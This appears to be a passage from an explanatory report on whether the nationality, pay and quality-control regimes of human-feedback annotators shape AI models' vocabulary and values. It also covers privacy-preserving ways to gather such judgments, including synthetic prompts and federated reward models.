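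Even if the preference is real, it would have a limited effect in the worked example. A 52.4% preference gives odds of only 1.2 to 1 with a penalty strength of 0.5, and 2.6 to 1 with a strength of 0.1. The example covers whole answers, so it can't predict how often a single word appears, but use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold. Something else probably contributed, or training greatly amplified the preference.

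#### What remains unknown

Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment excluded every abstract containing "delve" or the other best-known AI words, because people had started to react against those words. It also had no comparison group. Americans or Britons might have chosen the same abstracts just as often, in which case moving the work to another country would have made no difference.

Juzek and Ward leave several explanations open. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the preference could be generational. It could also come from the task, since people who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live. If so, paying annotators in Nairobi enough to read carefully might change the model's vocabulary more than hiring annotators in Ohio.

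There is also little public evidence that Africans supplied much of ChatGPT's preference data. Most of the labelers who answered the InstructGPT survey were Asian or American. In the best-documented African work on ChatGPT, which *Time* reported in 2023, Kenyans labeled toxic text so that OpenAI could filter it. That work would not normally teach a model which words to use in a scientific abstract.

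The words that models overuse have also changed. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in the later GPT-4o-mini's, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, or annotators may have grown tired of "delve", but a fixed feature of Nigerian English wouldn't explain the change by itself.

For a better test, researchers could recruit Nigerians, Indians and Americans of similar age and education, pay them comparably, and have them all choose between the same abstracts, which would differ only in these words. They could then train a separate copy of the same model on each group's choices and count how often each copy uses the words. If the copies used "delve" equally often, the annotators' country would be an unlikely cause, even if human feedback in general encourages the word.

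## How much of an annotator's own judgment survives instructions and AI feedback?

On many questions, little of an annotator's own judgment survives. Developers test annotators before hiring them, give them written rules, correct their answers and discard opinions that few others share. If an annotator in Nairobi and one in Ohio would both apply a rule correctly, it makes no difference which of them does the work. This is probably the best reason to think geography matters less than experiments with different groups of annotators suggest. But the rules tend not to settle questions where people's values differ, and the people who write the rules have values of their own.

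### What the rules settle in advance

Nvidia is one of the few developers to have published its annotator instructions in full. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons between AI answers, made by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

Suppose the career prompt came up in this project, with one answer that suggests resigning and another that suggests patience. The annotator would score each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then choose between them mainly on helpfulness. Much of this scoring has nothing to do with whether a tired employee should resign, since an answer that is repetitive or gets a fact wrong would lose points wherever the annotator lives.

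The nurse's version of the prompt probably wouldn't get that far, because annotators had to skip any prompt that contained real personal details or asked for medical advice. Nvidia's examples of prompts to skip include a question about what to do when feeling depressed.

Some of the rules reflect cultural judgments that Nvidia has already made for the annotator. In one example, annotators deduct two points if a user writes in Chinese and the model replies in English, but four if it replies in Japanese, because Nvidia considers it reasonable to assume that the user is fluent in English. An annotator in Chengdu whose parents can't read English would still have to apply the smaller penalty to the English reply.

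Apple's rules depend even more on the user's country. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document for annotators who compare a digital assistant's answers. An answer loses marks if it uses "soccer" with a British user or mentions the American tax authority in reply to a British tax question. But annotators must also mark down answers that dwell on the user's country for no reason, so a Canadian who wants a reading list shouldn't get only Canadian authors.

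In principle, these rules have annotators judge by the user's culture instead of their own, but this requires knowledge they may not have. An annotator in Manila can easily follow the rule about "soccer" but might not notice that a piece of career advice assumes American employment law. Such rules can therefore make local annotators more useful even though their opinions get less weight.

Apple enforces some of its rules through software that rejects the top satisfaction mark for an answer that is even slightly harmful, not fully truthful or too wordy. Its categories of harm include hate speech, dangerous advice and anything related to Apple's own brand. But annotators still have some freedom. Apple suggests that they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive as the user, and on the career prompt they would draw on their own views to answer that.

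#### When the rules change and the annotators don't

The rules can also change while the annotators stay where they are. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarizes an investigation into about 200 annotators who work on Apple's models at the Barcelona office of Transperfect, a contractor. According to Politico, Apple issued new guidelines in March 2025, after Donald Trump's election, that removed sections on intolerance and systemic racism and added vaccines, elections, Gaza and diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics.

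Apple denied any shift in policy but didn't deny the specific edits. Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. If Politico is right about the edits, the instructions in Barcelona changed within months of an American election, though the timing doesn't prove that the election caused the change. Apple describes the contractors' work as evaluating its models, so it isn't clear whether their scores are also used to train the models.

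### A disputed answer goes through quality control

Suppose the rules don't determine which answer to the career prompt is better, and an annotator in Nairobi prefers the one that suggests patience. Her opinion counts only if it passes several checks.

#### The qualification test

Hiring is the first test of an annotator's judgment. For an earlier Nvidia dataset, candidates took a training course and completed trial assignments, and only those who passed could join, so whoever marked the assignments decided which judgments counted as good.

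A test like this can shrink national differences without removing them. Suppose 80% of candidates in one country and 50% in another share the examiner's view about resigning. If 90% of those who share it pass, compared with 30% of the others, then 92% and 75% of the people hired will share it, and the gap between the countries will fall from 30 points to 17.

#### The reviewer's correction

A reviewer may overrule the annotator. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that at least two people reviewed each annotation. The best evidence on how such review affects annotators comes from fieldwork in India.

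Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing work at two Indian annotation centers in 2022. Whenever a reviewer changed an annotator's verdict, the center recorded the original as an error, which lowered her accuracy rate. Managers also gave each annotator a "goodwill" score that depended partly on how compliant she was. An annotator who thought a reviewer was wrong therefore had good reason to keep quiet.

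Annotators responded by avoiding hard cases. One annotator couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could the colleagues she asked. One colleague told her to skip it because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. The client never learned that several people had found the item ambiguous.

Clients can overrule both annotators and reviewers. *Whose AI Dream?* describes three layers of checking at Indian firms. One analyst typically checked all the work of four or five annotators, then a senior analyst and a project manager checked it again. In one case, a client building self-driving cars rejected work because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, although the instructions hadn't mentioned that distinction. When an annotator pointed out that it was useless where a fence already kept the car away from the grass, his superiors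 dismissed this as laziness.

The same pattern appears outside India. In several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found that people higher up decided what the labels meant (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*). Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, argue that instructions carry the social categories of rich Western countries to annotators elsewhere, and through them into the data. If so, moving the work from Ohio to Nairobi might change the model very little, because annotators would still apply the client's categories.

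But nearly all of this fieldwork concerns pictures and products. A client can reasonably insist on its own definition of a road sign, but a developer that asks which answer people prefer presumably wants their actual preferences. Nobody seems to have done comparable fieldwork among annotators who compare chatbot answers, so it isn't clear how often reviewers overrule them on questions of taste.

#### The removal of outliers

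Finally, the developer compares her score with other people's. Nvidia collected three to five scores for each pair of answers, from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. It kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number.

Suppose the first answer suggests resigning and the second suggests patience.

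| Annotators' scores | Scores kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −1, +2, +2 | −2, −2, −1 | −2: resigning is better |
| −2, −2, +1, +2, +2 | +1, +2, +2 | +2: patience is better |
| −2, −2, +2 | all three | Nvidia discards the item |
| −1, −1, +1 | all three | 0: Nvidia publishes the item but doesn't train on it |

The first two rows differ only in the middle score. When one person moves from slightly preferring resignation to slightly preferring patience, the final verdict changes from −2 to +2. In each row, the two people who disagree with the majority disappear from the data.

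This kind of filtering can exaggerate a national difference. Suppose 60% of annotators in one country and 40% in another prefer patience, three annotators from the same country score each pair of answers, everyone scores −2 or +2, and the filter keeps only unanimous items. In the first country, 0.6³ ≈ 22% of items are unanimous for patience and 0.4³ ≈ 6% for resigning, so 77% of the remaining items favor patience. In the second country the figure is 23%, so filtering widens the gap between the countries from 20 points to 54. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first country's reward gap between the two answers triples, from 0.41 to 1.22.

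But the filter removes 72% of the items, so the model gets much less training on this question. The filter makes annotators' values matter on fewer questions but more strongly on those that remain. It isn't possible to say in general which effect is larger.

Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among their annotators (0.89, where 1 is perfect) and attribute it partly to this filtering. The figure is therefore poor evidence that people in 77 countries want the same answers. China's annotation standard instead produces consistency by letting an arbiter settle disagreements.

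The employer may also influence the scores. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and programming prompts, usually gave firm verdicts. Annotators from the company Translated, who handled other languages, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, although the prompts also differed. The United States supplied 57% of the annotators for general prompts but only 6% of those for other languages, so someone comparing the two groups could easily attribute a difference between employers to nationality.

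### What has replaced direct ratings

Developers can also avoid asking an annotator to judge each answer, mainly by using written principles, scoring guides and automatic checks, often in combination.

In Anthropic's original method for training on principles, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random from a list. It later chooses which of two answers better fits a principle. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that this leaves open what should happen when principles conflict. If one principle favors personal freedom and another favors caution, the verdict on the career prompt could depend on which one the model draws.

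A scoring guide is more specific. A specialist might award two points for offering five distinct ideas, three for including a change of job and one for warning about lost income. If two answers each offer five ideas, one that suggests resigning but doesn't mention lost income scores five, and one that suggests patience and warns about lost income scores three. If the specialist instead gave one point for the change of job and three for the warning, the first answer would score three and the second five.

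Automatic checks leave the least room for opinion. A program can confirm that an answer contains five ideas, but it can't judge whether advice to resign is wise. Wang and colleagues note that developers who use such checks for mathematics, logic and programming still stress the need for human feedback on other tasks. As training shifts toward problems with checkable answers, annotators' judgments make up a smaller share of the feedback, but they remain in the tasks where values matter most.

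#### How much of each do developers use?

The model reports describe these methods but don't give their proportions. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 lists human feedback alongside training on principles. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes automatic rules, a model that compares answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own answers using scoring guides, some written by people. No leading developer seems to have published the proportions in 2026 either.

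As Wang and colleagues point out, AI companies hire specialists even though they could use their own models instead, which is indirect evidence that human judgments still matter. The hiring doesn't show how much of the companies' training relies on those judgments.

#### Who writes the principles and guides?

AI feedback follows principles written mostly by developers' own staff and the specialists they hire. In January 2026 Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, replaced its list of principles with a long document written mainly by a handful of its employees. In an earlier experiment, the company asked about 1,000 members of the public to help draft principles, but all of them were Americans. The people who write a developer's principles may therefore be less geographically varied than its annotators.

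Specialist feedback can come from many countries. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI collected scoring criteria from 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Patients in those countries might have wanted different things from an answer than the physicians did. Many better-paid specialist jobs are also closed to people in Kenya or the Philippines, so scoring criteria used for training may draw on fewer countries than this test did.

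### Do annotators' preferences reach the AI judges?

There is some evidence that annotators' own judgment survives. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and respecting non-Western views. They did this for two sets of human safety judgments, one collected by Anthropic and one by Peking University.

In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, and in some others, no principle favored either answer. Written principles can't settle these cases, so a person or a model still has to choose.

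Even when the principles agreed on an answer, annotators chose the other one 29% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because Anthropic had told its annotators to use their own intuitions and they had never seen these principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs, and the study counts the principles as agreeing even if one favors an answer and the other 20 are neutral. Still, replacing annotators with this list would have changed a fair number of choices.

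The researchers then trained two reward models on each set of human choices. On Anthropic's data, these models went against agreed principles about 22% of the time. Buyl and colleagues also worked out which principle each judge tended to favor when two conflicted. One reward model ranked 14% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators, and the other 21%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.

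A judge trained on particular annotators can inherit many of their priorities, though one reward model gave respect for non-Western views far less priority than the annotators had. The inherited priorities also didn't carry over to a small Llama chat model trained with a reward model, which ranked 71% of the pairs differently from the annotators, compared with 69% before that training. Neither dataset separates annotators by country, so the study can't show whether judges inherit national preferences in the same way.

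A developer that uses another company's model as its judge may pick up the preferences of annotators it never hired. Moonshot used existing preference data to give Kimi K2 its initial ability to judge answers. If the people who produced such data came mostly from one country, AI feedback could spread their preferences to models whose developers employ nobody there. This is plausible, but no one seems to have traced a national preference from annotators to another developer's model in this way.

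The best-measured human bias in these systems is a preference for long answers, and nothing suggests that it differs by country. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites estimates that a simple rule favoring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 57.7% in the PRISM dataset, compared with about 50% for guessing. The paper also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight preference for length.

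Instructions may reduce biases such as a preference for long answers, though it's hard to be sure. Nvidia told annotators to concentrate on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written explanations mentioned style. But annotators know which reasons they are expected to give, and someone who likes an answer because it is long can sincerely describe it as complete.

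A model can also influence the annotator. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers leaned toward an AI's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. If an annotator in Nairobi sees a model's answer before giving her own, hers may partly repeat it, and the developer would then record it as a Kenyan judgment. Nvidia banned its annotators from using AI tools, but a ban is hard to enforce on people who work from home.

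Researchers have begun to check AI judges against people from particular cultures, but these groups can be small and narrow. *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures, which is too few to distinguish a culture's preferences from those of the individual annotators. *Jury Duty* (2026), which tests AI judges of images, used ten annotators aged 24 to 30, recruited through university social media groups. Each spent at least ten hours a week on the relevant country's social media. An AI judge that matched them perfectly might still be poor at predicting the preferences of older people in the same cultures.

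## Do models' values follow the countries their feedback came from?

Models' values don't follow the countries their feedback came from in any simple way. Chinese companies seldom send annotation abroad, yet their models answer moral survey questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. The developer's country is easier to detect when models describe politicians or discuss subjects that a government censors, and official content rules probably explain more of that than annotators' opinions do. Models' opinions do shift during the training stages that use human feedback, but those stages can also use other models' answers and rules written by the developer. No comparison of finished models seems to have isolated the annotators' effect.

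### Giving a model a questionnaire

Researchers usually give a model an existing survey and compare its answers with people's. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). One OpenAI model trained on human feedback gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Its answers reflected the majority view of certain groups but not the disagreement within them.

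Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). According to Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), they still found gaps when they told models to answer as people from a particular country. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of 107 countries. The map's axes are survival against self-expression values and traditional against secular-rational values, the same two World Values Survey contrasts that Zhang and colleagues used. The models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which the researchers attributed to the training text.

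Other studies measure closeness with cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of answers. Suppose an American and a model rate how justifiable divorce, casual sex and corporal punishment are, from 1 to 10. The American answers 8, 6 and 4, and the model answers 6, 5 and 4. Subtracting each one's average leaves (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). The model's ratings are half as far apart but follow the same pattern, so the similarity is 1. Someone who answered 4, 6 and 8 would have a similarity of −1 to both.

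### Chinese models with American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues used this measure on ten American and ten Chinese models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They gave each model a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable, 20 times in each condition. The human answers came from about 1,000 people for the questionnaire and 5,000 for the survey, split between the US and China.

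Both groups of models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Like the Americans, the models gave especially high ratings to statements about protecting others from harm. The models also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

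The moral questionnaire distinguishes poorly between Chinese and American respondents. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese respondents, although the models' lean toward Americans was much larger. Five models refused some of the survey questions, such as the one on abortion, so the researchers left these models out of the main survey comparison.

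Even so, this is probably the best evidence that annotators' national values don't pass straight into models. If they did, models trained by companies that rely on annotators in Guizhou or Shanxi should resemble Chinese respondents more than they do. The inference is not conclusive, because these companies don't disclose how much human feedback they used or whether any of it concerned moral questions.

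Nguyen and Ahmad's own study, which repeated the map exercise with 12 models, points to the same conclusion. All ten models they could place, four of them Chinese, fell in the self-expression half of the map. Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was closer to the 2024 average for GPT models than OpenAI's GPT-4o was.

Other methods give more mixed results. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) describes a test in which American and Chinese models judged statements in their "native" languages. Alibaba's Qwen closely matched the values that an established cultural index assigns to China. DeepSeek resembled the American models on acceptance of hierarchy and scored highest of all the models on indulgence. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), which also covers European and Middle Eastern models, reports no statistically significant link between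 a model's region and its position on American politics. If anything, the American models were more often center-right, and the Chinese and Middle Eastern ones slightly more often center-left.

### Politicians and censored subjects

Regional differences are clearer when models describe people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from eight countries about 3,991 politically relevant figures, using a simple "tell me about" prompt in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

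Western models were relatively favorable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The models from Arab countries, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were less favorable to such figures and differed most from the rest, though two models are weak evidence about the Gulf in general. American models answering in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

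Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favored progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to figures associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority. In China, Baidu's model supported China and Russia more than Alibaba's did. Google and xAI can presumably hire much the same annotators, so company policy seems more likely than geography to explain the gap between their models. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models.

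#### The effect of government rules

China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

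Pan and Xu then tested other explanations. If gaps in Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the cause was Chinese developers' weaker technology or different customers, the gap should also appear on harmless subjects, but it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was based on a version released before the rules took effect. It also came out of academic research, which might instead explain why it refused less.

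The study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Still, annotators' private opinions would not easily explain why the refusals are concentrated on subjects the government censors. Annotators may have helped carry out the policy, since China's annotation standard has them learn to recognize unsafe content. In that case, human feedback would have transmitted the government's values, whatever the annotators thought.

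*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models asked in Chinese often neither comply nor openly refuse, so an audit that counts only explicit refusals may understate the effect.

### Before and after the later training

Some developers publish both a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, and the finished chat version. Comparing the two shows whether the opinions expressed in the model's answers changed in the later stages.

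Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this for Falcon 3 from the United Arab Emirates, Llama 3.1 from the United States and Qwen 2.5 from China. They used 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of American voters and a scale on which lower scores are more Democratic. The models all moved left, Qwen by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. All three ended near −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for self-described strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a similar shift in three model families.

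Annotators in three countries who expressed their own national views would be unlikely to push models to the same spot on the American political spectrum. The developers may instead have used similar data, or all rewarded a cautious, caring tone that happens to go with liberal answers. The survey also covers only American policy, so it couldn't have revealed a distinctly Emirati or Chinese outlook.

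The shift may partly be an illusion. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and a model whose answers follow no consistent political pattern will average out near the center. The chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans, so later training may have made the models' answers more consistent as well as moving them. But the base models weren't simply answering at random, because their usual answers stayed the same more than 85% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

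#### Taking sides between countries

A similar comparison on foreign affairs had a very different result. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, so that a habit of picking the first country named wouldn't look like favoritism.

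In six of the seven families, later training moved the model in the direction one might expect from where its developer is based. All three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable, with Yi the exception. If either direction were equally likely for each model, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Its base model was close to neutral, but its chat version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1.

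Both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The later training brought its answers closer to those of American liberals on abortion, guns and health care, and closer to China's side in international disputes. It may therefore be a mistake to ask which single country a model's values come from, because the answer can depend on the subject.

Bladon and Bent didn't study annotators, despite their paper's title. They acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the later training caused the result, or whether anyone intended it. The base models may also have had leanings that the test didn't bring out.

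### Text, copied answers and language

The oldest rival explanation for models' values is training text. About half of the text on the web is in English, according to an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite, so a Chinese developer that needs as much text as possible will train on a lot of English. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that pretraining can affect even the reward model, which is supposed to represent annotators. Reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned toward words about agency (roughly, individual achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma leaned toward words about communion, or ties to other people. The base models already differed in the same way. But training text alone can't easily explain why models' opinions shift so much after pretraining.

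Copying from American models would explain more. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation can transfer opinions. They trained models on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of a particular group, such as Democrats or Republicans. They then distilled some of these models into smaller ones. The smaller models picked up the same leanings even when their training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

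Liu and colleagues also found that such leanings can be hard to remove. Fine-tuning on an even mix of both groups' answers removed them, but a common form of preference training on an equally balanced mix barely changed them. If a Chinese developer fine-tunes a model on answers copied from an American model, local annotators who only compare the new model's later answers may not change its opinions much.

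Ordinary public datasets can have the same effect. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of a sample as neutral on controversial topics, which probably explains why training on WildChat made their models more neutral. Developers may also want their models to be neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that 3% of answers from Gemma's base model were neutral, compared with 22% from its chat version. Neutral answers were also more common in the chat versions of Llama and Qwen than in their base models.

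The language of the prompt tends to have only a small effect on a model's values. In the survey comparison by Haslett and colleagues, asking in a population's own language raised a model's similarity to that population by about 0.04, and telling the model that it was Chinese or American had a similar effect. Language can matter more for particular models. Mistral, a French model, disfavored France in English and slightly favored it in French. However, it put only 9% of its probability on the permitted answers in English, so the English measurement is not very reliable.

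### Do the answers survive a change of wording?

The main objection to all this work is that a model's "values" may be an artifact of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the assumptions that cultural alignment is a stable property of a model and that prompts can reliably make a model adopt a particular culture's outlook, and found that neither held.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between 30 differently worded instructions, then divided the total by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases the result exceeded 1, so the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by as much as 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral wording.

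This is a serious problem for ranking models by how Western they are, but less of a problem for the finding that they all lean the same way. The calculation divides by the spread between models, so a group of very similar models will produce a high ratio even if every one of them differs clearly from Chinese respondents.

Newer studies have partly answered the objection. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instructions in several ways, including dropping the request to pretend to be an American voter. Agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. It stayed above 0.6 when they asked models to answer "as an LLM". But these averages leave out ten of the 43 models, which took no position on at least half of the questions under at least one wording.

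Forced choice is harder to defend. Buyl and colleagues avoided it by having models write freely first, although the same model then graded the text. Bladon and Bent checked its effect directly by asking their chat models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing a side. Gemma chose against China more often than in the forced-choice test. Qwen, which had favored China by 18 to 1, chose it only about half the time.

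## How can developers gather judgments from more countries without exporting users' data?

The simplest way is to have annotators in any country judge answers to prompts that no user wrote, so no user's data crosses a border. A developer that wants feedback on real conversations can instead hire annotators in the users' own country and train a reward model there. Either way, the developer still has to decide how much each country's judgments should count, which requires personal data about its annotators.

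| Method | What leaves the users' country | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators write the prompts | Nothing from users | The prompts may not resemble what users ask |
| A model writes synthetic prompts | Invented prompts modeled on real ones | Rare topics may disappear |
| Software removes identifying details | Edited conversations | Some users may still be recognizable |
| Local annotators work on local servers | Only their choices | Choices alone can't train a model |
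| Each country trains a reward model | Model updates or scores | Updates can reveal the training data |

### Replacing users' prompts

Annotators can write their own prompts and then choose between several answers, as in PRISM. The main privacy risk is that they may describe a real patient or relative. The method takes more time per comparison than judging answers to ready-made prompts, but it is practical, since OpenAI used it for most of the InstructGPT fine-tuning data. However, an annotator who invents a tired nurse's question may leave out the details that make a real nurse's question hard to answer.

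A developer that wants to compare countries can collect prompts from each of them, translate them and have annotators everywhere judge the same set.

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to make synthetic prompts more realistic. The developer takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on users' real prompts with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single prompt can noticeably affect the result. The model then writes many synthetic prompts. To make these match the real ones more closely, the developer counts how many real prompts fall into each cluster of similar prompts, adds noise to the counts, and selects synthetic prompts in roughly those proportions. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the synthetic prompts did about as well as models trained on real ones.

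This requires an extra round of training, and the developer still needs a legal basis for using the real prompts. The noise hides unusual subjects as well as individual users. If it typically changes each count by about 20, a topic with 5,000 real prompts will hardly be affected, but one with ten could vanish. Countries with few users would probably lose the most local detail, and these may be the countries whose judgments the developer most needs.

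Removing personal details from real conversations keeps more of what users asked. But according to the same paper, annotators who remove these details see the sensitive text first. Software in the users' country would therefore have to remove them before any annotator abroad logs in. Even then, the nurse in Lyon might still be recognizable, or her question might have become too vague to judge.

### Keeping annotation in the users' country

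Suppose the nurse's chat stays on a server in Frankfurt, and annotators in Lyon log in to compare two answers to it. The server records that an annotator preferred answer B in conversation 4,817. If only that record goes to California, the developer's engineers there learn nothing about the nurse, but they can't train a reward model on it, because training also requires the text of the prompt and both answers.

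Exporting only the choices therefore works if the developer supplied the prompts and already has the text. For real conversations, the training also has to happen in Frankfurt, and the engineers in California could not view the chats remotely, since viewing them from abroad can count as a transfer.

Local annotation has its own privacy risk. An annotator in Lyon is more likely than one in Nairobi to know the nurse or her hospital. The developer could assign her chat to annotators in another part of France or elsewhere in Europe.

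Annotating data where the users live also costs more when they live in a rich country. At five minutes each, 10,000 comparisons take about 833 hours. This labor costs about $1,250 at the $1.50 an hour that some Kenyan annotators earn and $12,500 at the American median of $15, before the cost of offices, managers and secure servers. Chinese companies already keep most annotation at home on a large scale, so the method is feasible. But it supplies only French or European judgments on French conversations. A developer that also wants to know what Kenyans think of the answers still needs prompts that can leave Europe.

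### Training a reward model in each country

Federated training combines what models have learned in several places without collecting the underlying data in one place. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, developed a version for preference data:

1. A central server sends some of the participants, called clients, a copy of a model.
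2. Each client trains its copy on its own preference data to pick the better of two answers.
3. The clients return their updated copies, without the data, and the server averages them into one model.
4. The server sends out the new model and repeats the process, 500 times in these experiments.
5. The finished model judges answers to the developer's own prompts, and the main model learns from those judgments.

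The researchers envisioned individual users' devices as the clients, but a data center in each country could be one too. They tested the method on preference data from OpenAI's early work on summaries, treating each of 53 annotators as a client. An automated judge preferred a small Gemma model's summaries to human-written ones 67% of the time before this training and up to 87% of the time afterwards. For a larger Llama model, the figure rose from 77% to as much as 92%.

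These gains show that the method can work, but Wu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the combined data, so it is unclear how much accuracy a developer loses by leaving the data where it is. OpenAI's annotators had also met occasionally to agree on standards, so the test involved less disagreement than one might expect between countries.

#### When the clients disagree

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 clients in four groups, which differed in whether they liked elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they liked humor. With ten clients in each group, the combined reward model predicted a client's choices correctly only 50% of the time, no better than chance, because the opposing preferences canceled out.

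But after ten short training steps on a client's own data, the model was right 93% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize humor and difficulty from all the clients' data, and needed only a little local data to learn what each client preferred. Countries could likewise build a shared reward model together, then each finish training its own version locally.

The approach worked less well when the groups were unequal. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the model reached only 62% accuracy after the same ten steps, because training had favored the majority. When Kim and colleagues instead drew one client from each group in every round, plus one more at random, accuracy rose to 92%. Training for twice as long without this correction also closed most of the gap. Kim and colleagues also developed a way to find the groups automatically, which would be useful because people who share preferences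 may live in different countries.

A repeat of the comparison used 34 real annotators from OpenAI's summary data. After local training, reward models that began with the corrected method predicted an annotator's choices 64% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary federated training and 61% for a model first trained on everyone's data in one place. With a larger model, the figures were 72%, 71% and 66%. Keeping the data separate therefore did not seem to reduce accuracy. The evidence is thin, though, because there were few annotators, their results varied widely, and the main comparison comes from a single run.

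#### Countries that return only scores

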